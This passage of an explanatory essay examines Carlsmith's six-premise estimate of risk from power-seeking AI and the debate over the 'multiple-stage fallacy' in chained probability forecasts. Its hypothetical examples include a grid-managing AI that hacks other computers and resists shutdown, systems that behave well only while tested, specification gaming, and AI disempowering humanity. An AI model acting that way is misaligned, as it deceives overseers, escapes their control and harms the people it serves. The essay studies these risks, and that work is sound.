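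Carlsmith calls an AI system's behaviour "misaligned" when its designers did not intend it and it results from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudges a share price is incompetent but not misaligned. His example of misalignment is an AI that runs an electricity grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but in certain storms its objectives lead it to supply only town A. This could do serious but limited harm. The AI would be far more dangerous if it broke into other computers to calculate better ways of supplying town A, or resisted when engineers tried to disconnect it.

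The grid AI could do these things without valuing power for its own sake. More computing power would help it supply town A, and so would staying switched on. Both would also help with almost any other objective, so a system that plans and understands its situation has a reason to seek them. The idea that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones is called instrumental convergence. In a simple example, OpenAI trained two teams of AI players to play hide-and-seek in a simulated room. It rewarded them only for hiding or finding, but they learned to seize the room's blocks and ramps and lock them in place. It is unclear how much planning this involved.

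One objection is that people also plan strategically, and most don't spend their lives pursuing power. Carlsmith replies that this depends on how much effort it takes to get power. Few people try to found a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. A system with abilities far beyond those of the people around it might often be able to gain power that easily.

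A stronger objection is that training could produce a planner that never considers seeking power, even when its objectives are wrong in other ways. Carlsmith accepts that this is possible, since instrumental convergence is an empirical claim, and he lists it among the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead. But he thinks it would be delicate to achieve, because the system would have to keep overlooking an option it can recognise as useful. Alexander Turner and colleagues have tried to support the claim of instrumental convergence with mathematical theorems. Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that such theorems do not establish the version of the claim that an argument for catastrophe needs. Carlsmith's own case is informal and does not rest on the theorems, so this criticism does not undermine it, though it also lacks the support of a proof.

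### Safe on every input, or only on those it meets

Carlsmith calls a system fully PS-aligned (PS for power-seeking) if it would not seek power in unintended ways on any input that the laws of physics allow. It is practically PS-aligned if it does not do so on any input it will actually receive. If the grid AI would break into other computers only in a kind of storm that never comes, it would be practically but not fully PS-aligned.

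Designers who fall short of full PS-alignment must therefore make the system's objectives safe on some set of inputs, and then keep it from receiving any others.

The first job is difficult because designers usually shape objectives indirectly. An AI that earned points in a boat race by hitting green blocks learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Even a perfect measure of success may not produce the intended objective. If every maze in training has a green arrow at the exit, a system may learn to look for green arrows, and it will go to the wrong place once somebody moves the arrow.

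For the second job, developers can limit a system's abilities or its circumstances. A system that is good at cancer research and bad at hacking can still be very useful. Carlsmith compares this to hiring a contractor who wants money for himself. The employer keeps him away from the company's bank account, and the law discourages him from stealing. But this works only if the contractor is not too good at hacking or avoiding detection, and developers have strong incentives to keep making systems more capable.

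Testing an AI system raises a problem that testing an aeroplane does not. A system that can tell when people are testing it, and that would achieve more of its objective after deployment, has a reason to behave well until then.

Carlsmith expected full PS-alignment to be very difficult, especially with methods like today's machine learning, but he was much less sure that practical PS-alignment would be. His third premise depends on practical PS-alignment, so he could give it less than an even chance despite his pessimism about controlling AI systems' objectives.

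### The premises and their probabilities

Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The last column multiplies them as the argument proceeds.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, people will be able to build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Practically PS-aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
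| 4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss of power will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for premise 1 is Carlsmith's own forecast, which draws on Open Philanthropy's research and on expert opinion. Cotra's model put the chance of transformative AI by 2070 slightly above 65%, and the median Metaculus forecast for the first AGI was 2038. AI experts gave inconsistent answers in a survey. Depending on the wording, the median chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066 was above 30% or above 50%, but the chance of full automation of labour by then was only 3% or 10%. Carlsmith spent little time on this premise and encouraged readers with other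 timelines to use their own number.

In premise 2, Carlsmith assigns an 80% chance that, once APS systems are feasible, people will have strong incentives to build AI with this particular combination of properties. This is not the chance that somebody will try to build an APS system, or that advanced AI will be profitable, which he takes for granted. His main reason for expecting such incentives is that many valuable jobs, such as running a company or a research programme, consist largely of choosing actions for their consequences.

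He also counts cases in which a planner is the cheapest way to get the work done, though nobody wants a planner for its own sake. Similarly, if the cheapest tables are flammable, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would be just as happy with fireproof ones. The other 20% covers a future in which specialised systems do the work without together forming a strategically aware planner. Carlsmith took this seriously because people have often been wrong to assume that AI will need the same abilities as humans for a given task. He does not say how large an incentive must be to count as strong, so readers may disagree about the premise without noticing that they mean different things by it.

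On premise 3, Carlsmith thought that training a system hard against any visible attempt to seek power might help a lot. He expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems, and developers to fear lawsuits, regulation and harm to themselves. Successful deception seemed to him a fairly specific behaviour, because the system has to care about what happens after deployment, gain enough from deceiving people to make it worthwhile, and escape detection by people looking for exactly this.

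People would, however, be tempted to use a system that works. Carlsmith imagines that scientists have engineered chimpanzees that are more intelligent than people and will design vaccines and business strategies in return for food and entertainment. In a pandemic, people would face great pressure to let them design a vaccine, even if everyone knew that the chimpanzees would seize power given the chance. Anyone who refused their help could lose elections or markets to people who accepted it. After weighing all this, he settled on 40%.

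The probability rises to 65% for premise 4 because premises 2 and 3 already describe a world in which misaligned systems are tempting to deploy. A trillion dollars in damage is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith expected smaller failures, which he calls warning shots, to come first. He thought people might respond to them well enough to prevent anything so large, but doubted they would do so reliably. Developers might correct the behaviour they saw without correcting the objective behind it, and more capable systems would be better at avoiding misbehaviour that people catch. Careless developers would also put pressure on careful ones. He compares the problem to climate change, which remains unsolved although scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

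Under premise 5, a very expensive disaster grows into the loss of human control over the future. Many competing systems could together leave people powerless, so the premise does not require one AI to rule the world. But these systems would need computing power, money and the use of factories or human workers, and they would face defenders with AI tools of their own. Disasters also provoke recalls, laws and treaties. Carlsmith notes that nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. He still settled on 40%, because a world that had allowed premise 4 to come true would already be in serious trouble.

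Carlsmith says he had not thought much about premise 6. It could be false if the AI systems that took over created a good future, perhaps because intelligent beings tend to arrive at sound values, but he sees little reason to count on that. The premise covers only a loss of power that people did not choose, and he leaves open whether humanity should one day decide to share power with AI.

### How much the 5% can move

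The product is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because such a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false. A laboratory might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. A system might escape before anyone decided to deploy it, or seek power without meeting the APS definition. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for these cases. He did not mean the estimate to cover all existential risk from AI, and he left out other dangers, such as people using obedient AI to dominate everyone else.

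The appendix reaches nearly the same figure with three premises. The first is unchanged at 65%. The second is the old premise 3 without the assumption of strong incentives, and Carlsmith gives it 35%, slightly less than before, because a misaligned system is less likely to look attractive if nobody has much reason to want it. The third is that deployed systems of this kind will disempower people on the scale of an existential catastrophe, at 20%. The product is

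0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.046.

His six original numbers imply 32% for the second of these premises and about 25% for the third, so the two versions agree fairly well. Carlsmith also restated both in positive terms, asking at each step for the chance that things turn out well. For the three-premise version this gives

0.35 + (0.65 × 0.65) + (0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80) = 0.95.

As Carlsmith acknowledges, the agreement is weak evidence that the figure is right, because he chose all the numbers after thinking for a long time in terms of six premises.

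Carlsmith also tried low and high values for the premises, and the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Because the estimate multiplies six probabilities, moderate changes to each can produce a range this wide. Their geometric mean is about 61%. If each were 86%, the result would be about 40%, and if each were 46%, it would be about 1%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

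### What the numbers were for

Carlsmith did not think he had worded the premises precisely enough for a prediction market, and he asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". He gave numbers because a phrase such as "significant risk" can hide a large disagreement. If one reader gives premise 3 a 10% chance and another gives it 90%, they know to argue about that premise. For the same reason, Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* asked reviewers for rough probabilities rather than words like "plausible".

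He also had two more general reasons to think his estimate might be too high. Detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and the people he talked to most about AI were mostly already worried about it. He tried to allow for both, but only roughly. His main conclusion, that people alive today face a substantial risk of seeing humanity lose control to AI, would hold at 3% or at 15%.

In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, explains that he had decided soon after releasing the report that 5% was too low. With 65% on premise 1, it implied a risk of only about 8% once people could build APS systems:

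0.051 ÷ 0.65 = 0.079.

He would therefore have had to feel 92% sure that all would be well when he saw machines that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion. He expected to feel far less sure than that.

Some increase was predictable if AI kept advancing. Carlsmith gives the example of a boat on a river that probably has a waterfall ahead, with a small chance that the waterfall is big enough to kill. As the boat goes on without passing a sign that rules out a waterfall, the passenger should become a little more worried, even if survival is still likely. But a consistent forecaster can't think it more than 50% likely that an estimate will later double, because if the chance of reaching 2p is q, today's estimate p must be at least 2pq. Carlsmith's estimate more than doubled, and he thought the most likely explanation might be that he had been wrong in 2021.

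He does not say in the note which premises he changed. Shorter timelines cannot fully explain the increase, because raising premise 1 to 100% and leaving the others unchanged gives only 7.9%. To get above 10%, he must also have become more pessimistic about what happens after people learn to build APS systems.

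## What the multiple-stage fallacy is, and when it is an error

Carlsmith's multiplication follows a rule that nobody in the dispute rejects. For three events, the chain rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B),

and each further event adds one more factor, conditional on everything before it. If the numbers on the right are correct, so is the product. An estimate built this way can therefore mislead in only two ways. Some of the numbers may be wrong, or the forecaster may treat the product as the probability of something other than all the stages happening.

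In March 2016 Yudkowsky described a pattern of such mistakes and named it the multiple-stage fallacy. He had previously called it the Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy, after the conjunction fallacy, which is the mistake of judging a detailed story more likely than one of its own parts. Someone who has learned to avoid that mistake may overcorrect by breaking an event into stages, multiplying their probabilities, and getting a probability that is far too low.

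### The component errors

The most obvious error is to multiply unconditional probabilities, as in the earlier example of the cancelled match. Forecasters who condition each stage on the earlier ones can still adjust too little. Someone who watches an unlikely candidate win four contests in a row will greatly revise their opinion of that candidate, but someone who only imagines the wins tends to keep most of their old opinion. Yudkowsky suspects people don't realise how much they would need to change their view of the world after so many surprises.

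Another error is to overlook alternative routes. If C can happen without A or B, then

P(C) = P(A and B and C) + P(C, but not both A and B),

and a forecaster who reports only the first term has left something out. A traveller who needs two trains to run on time in order to reach a meeting might also take a taxi.

The last error comes from a preference for middling probabilities. Suppose that an event really has a 50% chance, and that a forecaster who dislikes sounding too sure gives every stage 80%. The answer then depends on how many stages somebody chose to list:

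| Number of stages | Chance each stage needs for a total of 50% | Total if every stage gets 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 79% | 51% |
| 6 | 89% | 26% |
| 12 | 94% | 7% |
| 24 | 97% | 0.5% |

This forecaster's answer is almost exactly right with three stages but about a hundred times too low with 24. Yudkowsky adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages. He thinks people who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to the fallacy. They know that events people call 90% likely often happen less than 90% of the time, so they avoid the high probabilities that a long chain needs.

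### A hidden common cause

Adjusting too little does the most damage when one unknown fact affects every stage. Suppose that a new machine has to pass five tests. There is a 30% chance that its design is sound, in which case it has a 90% chance of passing each test. If the design is flawed, the chance is only 20% each time. Nobody can inspect the design directly, and the tests have no other influence on one another. Before testing begins, the chance of passing any particular test is

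0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41.

Multiplying five of these together gives about 1.2%. But the true chance that the machine passes all five tests is

0.3 × 0.9⁵ + 0.7 × 0.2⁵ = 0.177,

or about 18%, which is fifteen times higher.

The 41% is the probability, before any testing, that the machine will pass test five. It is the wrong number for the chain, because a machine that has already passed four tests almost certainly has a sound design.

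| Test | Chance the design is sound, given earlier passes | Chance of passing this test | Correct running product | Running product using 41% each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 66% | 66% | 27% | 17% |
| 3 | 90% | 83% | 22% | 7% |
| 4 | 98% | 88% | 20% | 3% |
| 5 | 99% | 90% | 18% | 1.2% |

A forecaster who understands all this might still adjust only halfway, using the midpoint between 41% and the correct figure at each later test. The product would then be about 6%, a third of the true value, even though the forecaster had conditioned on the earlier stages and honestly said so.

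If success at one stage makes success at the next less likely, as when a runner tires herself out winning her heat, multiplying the unconditional chances gives an answer that is too high rather than too low.

### Correlation or missed alternatives

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a LessWrong post, argues that people worry too much about missed alternatives and too little about correlation between the stages. Its example is Carlsmith's argument, in which it counts five premises before the final step to existential catastrophe. In principle, a catastrophe could follow from any of the 32 combinations of true and false premises, but the kind Carlsmith describes would nearly always involve the premises being true, so the other combinations add little to the risk. The post makes one exception, for the premise that alignment is hard, because people might lose control to a large network of AI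 systems that are each well behaved.

The example of the machine supports this ranking. If the listed stages account for 80% of an event's probability, leaving out the other routes makes the estimate a fifth too low. The list would have to miss more than nine-tenths of the probability to cause as large an error as ignoring the common cause did. That could happen with an event such as a war, which can start in many ways, but it is less likely when somebody has chosen the stages carefully.

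*Multiple stages of fallacy* argues that forecasters underestimate correlation partly because a single general belief affects several stages. Someone who thinks technology tends to advance in sudden jumps will expect AI to be hard to control and an AI takeover to succeed. Someone who thinks incentives usually defeat caution will expect companies to both build and deploy dangerous systems. When forecasters imagine an early stage going against their expectations, they can easily accept that one fact without revising the general belief that made it surprising.

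The other reason is that people often estimate these probabilities because somebody disagrees with them. Each stage that turns out as the other person expected is evidence that they understand the subject better. The post compares this to a trader who loses money on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. On Thursday the trader should be more hesitant to bet against the market on Boeing, even with a separate argument and no idea what was wrong with the first three arguments.

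The post offers only thin evidence for this, as it acknowledges. It uses the probabilities that reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave to his premises, and finds that 13 of the 15 correlations between pairs of premises are positive. If the correlations were independent and each was equally likely to be positive or negative, the probability that at least 13 would be positive is about 0.4%. But they aren't independent. They are also correlations across reviewers, so they show only that reviewers who were pessimistic about one premise were usually pessimistic about the others. That fits the idea of a shared general belief, but it doesn't show that any reviewer failed to allow for it.

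The post also cites a theorem about logical inductors, which are idealised reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements. If a simple procedure keeps producing statements and the reasoner assumes that the first n are all true, the probability it gives to the next one approaches 100% as n grows. The result concerns very long sequences, so a forecaster can't use it to work out how much to adjust after four or five stages.

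### Silver and the Republican nomination

Yudkowsky's main example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. The entry *Multiple stage fallacy* on Arbital, a reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the text, lists the six stages Silver thought Trump would have to pass: "free-for-all", "heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "winnowing", "delegate accumulation" and "endgame". Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%.

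By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures gave him a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets implied about 75%. To match the markets, a forecaster would have had to assign about 80% to one stage and 90% to the other. Yudkowsky says these numbers would have sounded overconfident to anyone without a market to consult. According to Arbital, the last stage proved unnecessary because Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the party's convention.

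This accounts for only part of Silver's error. Suppose he had given the last two stages a combined 75% and left the first four at 50% each. His forecast would have risen from 1.6% to 4.7%, which still implies that Trump would almost certainly lose. Most of the error must come from the first four stages. Correlation may have mattered there too, or Silver may have underestimated Trump's chances from the start.

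The comparison with the markets is also a little unfair to Silver. By March, traders knew how Trump had passed the first four stages, including the size of his victories and which rivals had dropped out. Silver's 50% had to account for every way Trump could pass them, including narrowly. A forecaster could, without contradiction, put the chance at 25% on average and 75% after a run of clear wins.

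Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports that Silver later wrote "we basically got the Republican race wrong". About six months before he accepted that Trump would win, he still put the odds "considerably" below 20%. Sam Wang, a rival forecaster, explained the miss differently. In the Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose*, Wang blamed Silver's site, FiveThirtyEight, for committing early to a mistaken theory, and stressed that forecasters must keep their biases out of the analysis. He thought forecasters could have recognised Trump as a serious contender by some point between July 2015 and January 2016, and that the nomination was nearly inevitable by early February. He admitted to a similar failure before the 2014 elections. If Wang is right, Silver might have done just as badly with a single overall guess.

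### Kaufman and cryonics

Yudkowsky's harshest criticism was of the blogger Jeff Kaufman (jefftk), who had estimated the chance that cryonics would work. Cryonics preserves people at very low temperatures after death, in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman had listed about thirty things that could go wrong and given each a probability. Yudkowsky called this an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. He said it used unconditional probabilities, ignored alternatives, and did everything possible to encourage middling numbers.

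Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, answered him point by point. Kaufman's probabilities had been conditional, as a footnote to the original explained. For instance, he had estimated the chance that his cryonics organisation would go out of business on the assumption that society had not collapsed first. He had also looked for alternative routes to revival and found none that mattered. His main route was to scan the brain and simulate it on a computer. He gave physical revival a chance of less than 0.1%, because the chemicals that protect tissue during freezing are so toxic. He also had not set out to reach a low number. Two friends had mostly persuaded him that cryonics was worthwhile, and he had decided in advance how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up.

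Kaufman conceded more about middling probabilities. The first version of his estimate had so many categories for "other" problems that these alone implied a 75% chance of failure, and he later corrected it. He suggested checking the parts of an estimate against the whole. For example, someone who gives a 50% chance to war with Russia and a 50% chance to war with China cannot also give a 50% chance to war with at least one of them, unless the two wars would only happen together.

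Kaufman also agreed that it is very hard to imagine several surprising successes and account for what they would imply. He had tried to do so in places. For example, he gave a low probability to brain simulation being too expensive, because computing will probably be cheap by the time anyone can simulate a brain. But a commenter on Yudkowsky's post doubted that anyone could do this properly for thirty stages. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that the early stages, getting frozen and staying frozen, would go well. If they did, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry. Most of the later dangers would then be smaller, especially the danger that nobody ever develops the technology to recover the information in a frozen brain.

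A successful industry plays the same role here as the sound design in the machine example. Kaufman's reply answers the cruder accusations but not this one. Nobody yet knows whether cryonics works, so it is unclear how much accepting this one would raise his estimate.

### The five-stage estimate of AI risk

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, made a more recent estimate of this kind in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's book about superintelligent AI. He listed five things that could each prevent misaligned AI from killing or disempowering everyone, and put the chance that all five would fail at 2.6%.

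| What could prevent the catastrophe | Chance that it does | Remaining chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training turns out to make them safe | 70% | 27% |
| More sophisticated safety methods work | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut them down | 60% | 3.2% |
| They are unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Adelstein expected to be accused of the multiple-stage fallacy and wrote, "I don't think I'm committing it here." He estimated each probability on the assumption that the earlier protections had failed. He thought Silver's case was different, because a candidate who has passed the first few stages will very likely pass the rest, whereas a misaligned AI might still fail to kill everyone. He also pointed out that people make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply the many probabilities on which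 an argument depends.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that saying one has conditioned on the earlier stages does not mean one has done so. His best evidence is an overlap between the second and third rows of the table. Adelstein's reasons for expecting more sophisticated methods to work include shaping an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, but the third stage applies only if such training has already failed. Harms suggests merging the two stages, which would require a 91% chance that alignment succeeds one way or another. Someone willing to assign 70% to each stage might hesitate to assign 91% to the merged one. If the merged stage got 70%, the final figure would be 8.6%, more than three times the original estimate.

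Adelstein had also recommended taking "the outside view" on each step, which means relying on a general sense of uncertainty instead of the details of the case. Harms shows the danger of this by splitting the next hundred years into single years. A 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in any given year sounds reasonable, but over a hundred such years it gives a 63% chance that the AI kills everyone. In this example, adding stages makes the risk look higher.

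Harms applies Adelstein's method of multiplying probabilities to the near miss. For a near miss to save humanity, an AI must do something frightening, and people must notice, join forces against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is about one in three, so 60% looks far too high. But Harms is also multiplying a chain of middling numbers, and the steps are obviously related. An incident frightening enough to unite the world's governments would also make a lasting ban more likely.

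Harms also points to other routes to disaster, including a single hostile system among many safe ones and a gradual loss of human influence. Adelstein considered deliberate misuse of AI separately and gave it 8%, so his 2.6% was not an estimate of the total danger from AI.

Harms would keep two stages: people might not build superintelligent AI, and if they do, things might turn out fine anyway. That removes the double counting, but it puts most of the difficulty into one number without showing how anyone arrived at it. Adelstein's figures imply about a 97% chance that humanity avoids this catastrophe once superintelligent AI exists, while Harms thinks anyone who puts the chance above 95% is overconfident or uninformed. They would disagree about this however many stages they used.

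Adelstein discussed the objection again with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, in *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (2026). Shapira, who put the risk at 50%, suspected Adelstein of committing the fallacy and was not persuaded by his estimate. In a comment under *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Shapira admitted failing to identify what was wrong with the stages during the debate, and credited Harms with doing so.

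### The case against the label

Yudkowsky's conclusion goes well beyond his list of errors. He wrote that he had never used this style of reasoning and recommended that nobody else use it. Arbital quotes him calling it "a doomed methodology".

One objection is that some outcomes do require several things to happen. In the comments on *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, one reader observed that a person is unlikely to both win the lottery and be struck by lightning. Cryonics also has to succeed at many separate points, so a low estimate for it is not evidence of a mistake.

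Kaufman also argued that the method works in ordinary use. Businesses estimate what share of people will complete a series of steps, such as visiting a website, opening an account and buying something, by estimating each step and multiplying. He said this does much better than guessing the overall rate. The comparison supports his case less than it seems to, because a business can measure the conditional probabilities by counting how many of the people who reached one step went on to the next. A forecaster of cryonics or AI has to imagine those probabilities, and Yudkowsky expects errors at that point.

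Someone who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters also used the technique all the time. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post quoted the remark from a discussion on Kaufman's Facebook page.

The evidence that the method fails was also very limited. Yudkowsky's post gave two examples, and only Silver's had a known outcome. Trump's nomination counts heavily against Silver's 2% forecast, since a 20% forecast would have given that result ten times the probability. But one outcome can't show whether forecasts made in stages do worse than other forecasts. That would require many forecasts of both kinds on similar questions, which is why Kaufman asked for more examples. *Multiple stages of fallacy* argues that the method gives answers that are systematically too low, but acknowledges that its author had not seen good empirical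 evidence of this.

The name is confusing because, as another commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out, it could mean either breaking an event into stages or making particular mistakes while doing so. Yudkowsky described the mistakes, but in Kaufman's case he seemed to treat the long list of stages as proof that Kaufman had made them. A single overall guess is also open to bias, because it brings back the original conjunction fallacy, in which a vivid and detailed story seems more likely than it should. Kaufman found that writing out the steps helped him with the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how much can go wrong with a plan.

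These objections show that the method should not be banned outright, but the component errors are still real. A critic making a useful accusation either identifies the stage with the wrong probability and explains what someone who had reached that stage would know, or names a route that the forecaster missed. Harms did this with the overlap between Adelstein's second and third stages. Yudkowsky did not do it for Kaufman, and the anonymous commenter supplied the missing argument.

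### The same error in reverse

If a catastrophe requires several steps, preventing any one of them avoids it, because the opposite of "A and B and C" is "not A, or not B, or not C". In Adelstein's estimate, for example, any one of five protections is enough to prevent catastrophe. If a reluctance to give extreme probabilities has made his estimate of catastrophe too low, it has made his estimate of safety too high by the same amount.

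People can therefore exaggerate a danger by listing many routes to it. If the routes are independent,

P(at least one happens) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Ten routes with a 2% chance each give a total chance of 18%. A forecaster who is reluctant to go below 10% for any of them would get 65%. A long list can make a danger seem likely even if nobody assigns explicit numbers.

A hidden common cause has the same effect. Suppose the five tests in the earlier example are safeguards, and a disaster happens if any of them fails. Each has a 41% chance of holding, so multiplying these chances as if they were independent gives a 98.8% chance of disaster. The true figure is 82%, because the safeguards tend to hold or fail together.

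*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's reference pages, uses Carlsmith's six premises as an example of a conjunctive model. Its disjunctive example is a later argument by Soares, in which any one of several failures is enough to cause a catastrophe. Soares had already accused Carlsmith of the multiple-stage fallacy when he made this argument. The entry treats both models as simplifications, since a disaster might happen if two conditions are true together or if a third is true by itself.

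A list of alternatives therefore needs as much justification as a chain of stages. In a discussion of Soares's approach on the same forum, the commenter violet hour argued that defenders of the approach must show, for each failure on the list, that catastrophe would be likely even if everything else went well. Otherwise an item may depend on further conditions that the list leaves out. For example, having little time to prepare for advanced AI leads to catastrophe only if the problem also proves too hard to solve in that time.

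## Whether the six-premise estimate is too low for this reason

Soares called Carlsmith's report clear and well reasoned, and agreed that the risk of catastrophe by 2070 was at least 5%, but thought the true figure was far higher. His review, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, mostly disputes Carlsmith's beliefs about AI and about how people would respond to it. In a shorter part at the end, Soares accuses him of the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith added replies throughout the text, which help show how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

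### Halving at every stage

Soares imagined a forecaster who puts every stage near 50% to look reasonably uncertain. Multiplying n such stages gives roughly 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for the six premises and 12.5% for the three in Carlsmith's appendix. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, close to their geometric mean of 4.4%. Soares worried that the figure depended more on the number of stages than on the evidence.

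This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Carlsmith got about 5% from each version separately. If he had given every premise a probability of 50%, the six-premise version would have produced about 1.6% and the three-premise version 12.5%. His actual probabilities have a geometric mean of 61% for the six premises and 36% for the three. Someone who was only avoiding extreme numbers would have no reason to give such low probabilities on the shorter list.

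The agreement between Carlsmith's six-premise and three-premise versions doesn't rule out this problem either. He tried to keep them consistent, so if the six-premise total was too low, the three-premise total would be too low as well. A proper test would give the six-premise version to one group of forecasters and the three-premise version to another.

Soares ran a small version of this test on himself. He gave the three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He then guessed that the six-premise version would give a lower result, and chose its numbers offhand, to the nearest five points. He gave those premises 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He took the gap as a sign that he had not fully allowed for the fallacy, and said that his real estimate was higher than both figures.

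The totals moved in the direction he expected, but this was one person's rough guess, and he knew which result would support his argument. Raising two of the six numbers by five points each would close the gap. If Carlsmith's estimate were off by the same proportion, the true figure would be 5.7% instead of 5.1%. Carlsmith's error could be larger, because his middling probabilities leave more room for error than answers that are all 85% or above.

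### How far the later premises should rise

Soares expects the error because he thinks the stages share a hidden cause. In his view, once the first one or two have come true, the later ones should be so probable that splitting the claim into more stages would hardly lower the total. Carlsmith's probabilities don't follow that pattern: in order, they are 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%.

The conditional probabilities don't have to rise at every step, because a later premise can be a much stronger claim than an earlier one. Carlsmith agreed with the general point, though, and suggested what might link his premises: Yudkowsky being right about AI in general, a fast takeoff concentrated among a few developers, or widespread incompetence. He saw less of a link between how hard alignment is and how well the world responds. Alignment could turn out to be hard without making governments any more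 careless. Learning that alignment is hard might still make him trust Yudkowsky more, and so expect more carelessness, even though the difficulty wouldn't have caused it.

Of the report's numbers, Soares's criticism applies most clearly to the probability of premise 5, in which the damage grows until humanity loses power permanently. Carlsmith conceded more on this premise than on any other. He said he had been thinking about revising its probability, because a trillion dollars of damage and full disempowerment might be more closely correlated than he had assumed. He did not give a new number, but doubling the old one from 40% to 80% would raise his total from 5.1% to 10.3%.

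### How conjunctive the argument really is

Carlsmith anticipated this objection in the report, where he cites Yudkowsky's account of the fallacy and Kaufman's discussion of it. He concedes that the biases they describe may remain despite his attempts to correct for them. But he adds that stating an argument in very few premises can hide how many things it requires, and that a bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better.

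In his replies to Soares he went further, saying that every argument has a true degree of conjunctiveness, which a good formulation should capture. Multiplying probabilities is right when a prediction needs several unrelated things to happen. For Trump's nomination, he thought a forecaster should find the fact that connects the stages, perhaps that Trump is a very effective campaigner, and make it a premise. The forecaster would also have to allow for Trump winning even if he isn't a very effective campaigner.

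By this standard, one weakness of Carlsmith's list of premises is that it omits takeoff speed and general competence, which he named as possible links between them. He discusses both in the report, so they influenced his numbers, but a reader can't tell by how much. He told Soares that he hoped to try versions of the argument built around such factors.

Carlsmith has a better answer to the charge that he missed other routes to catastrophe. Almost any scenario in which AI takes power from humanity involves more than a trillion dollars of damage, and nearly all the leading ones also involve strong incentives to build the AI and a hard alignment problem. The main exceptions he could think of were AI that people build without such incentives, and cases where alignment is easy but people fail at it anyway. He doubted that these made up close to half of the risk. Even if they made up half, including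 them would only double his estimate, to about 10%. When he asked Soares for further routes, Soares mostly named one already in the report, the accidental deployment of systems that nobody found attractive to deploy.

Carlsmith also thought that three premises was close to the minimum: AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it. A reasonable person can be unsure about each for different reasons. Soares accepted that some arguments are conjunctive by nature, but objected that Carlsmith had treated catastrophe as the conjunctive outcome, when he thinks it is survival that requires many things to happen.

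### An argument in which survival needs everything

Soares objected that Carlsmith's positive restatement, with its 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe, changes an "and" into an "or", so a forecaster who puts each premise near 50% will get a 63/64 chance of avoiding catastrophe with six premises and 7/8 with three. Carlsmith answered that he had been trying to correct a different bias, in which people feel it is virtuous to be sceptical and so give a low probability to whatever claim they are reading. The positive version may help with that bias, but it doesn't guard against the multiple-stage fallacy.

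Soares wanted a conjunctive argument for survival to set beside the conjunctive argument for catastrophe. In his example, humanity reaches 2070 alive only if

1. it has at least 20 years to prepare,
2. the technical problem of alignment is fairly easy, and
3. AI researchers take alignment seriously and deal with it competently.

Someone trying to sound uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which makes the chance of survival

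0.50 × 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.225.

Soares said these were not his own numbers. He wanted to show that the same modest habits of estimation can produce a 5% chance of catastrophe or a 22.5% chance of survival, depending on which outcome is broken into a list of requirements. The two figures leave 72.5% unaccounted for, so anyone who accepts both sets of probabilities must conclude that at least one list includes a condition that isn't necessary.

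Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that survival needs all three conditions. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and mediocre researchers might solve an easy problem. His objection is easy to put into numbers. Assume that humanity certainly survives if all three conditions hold, and let s be its chance of surviving if at least one doesn't. Then

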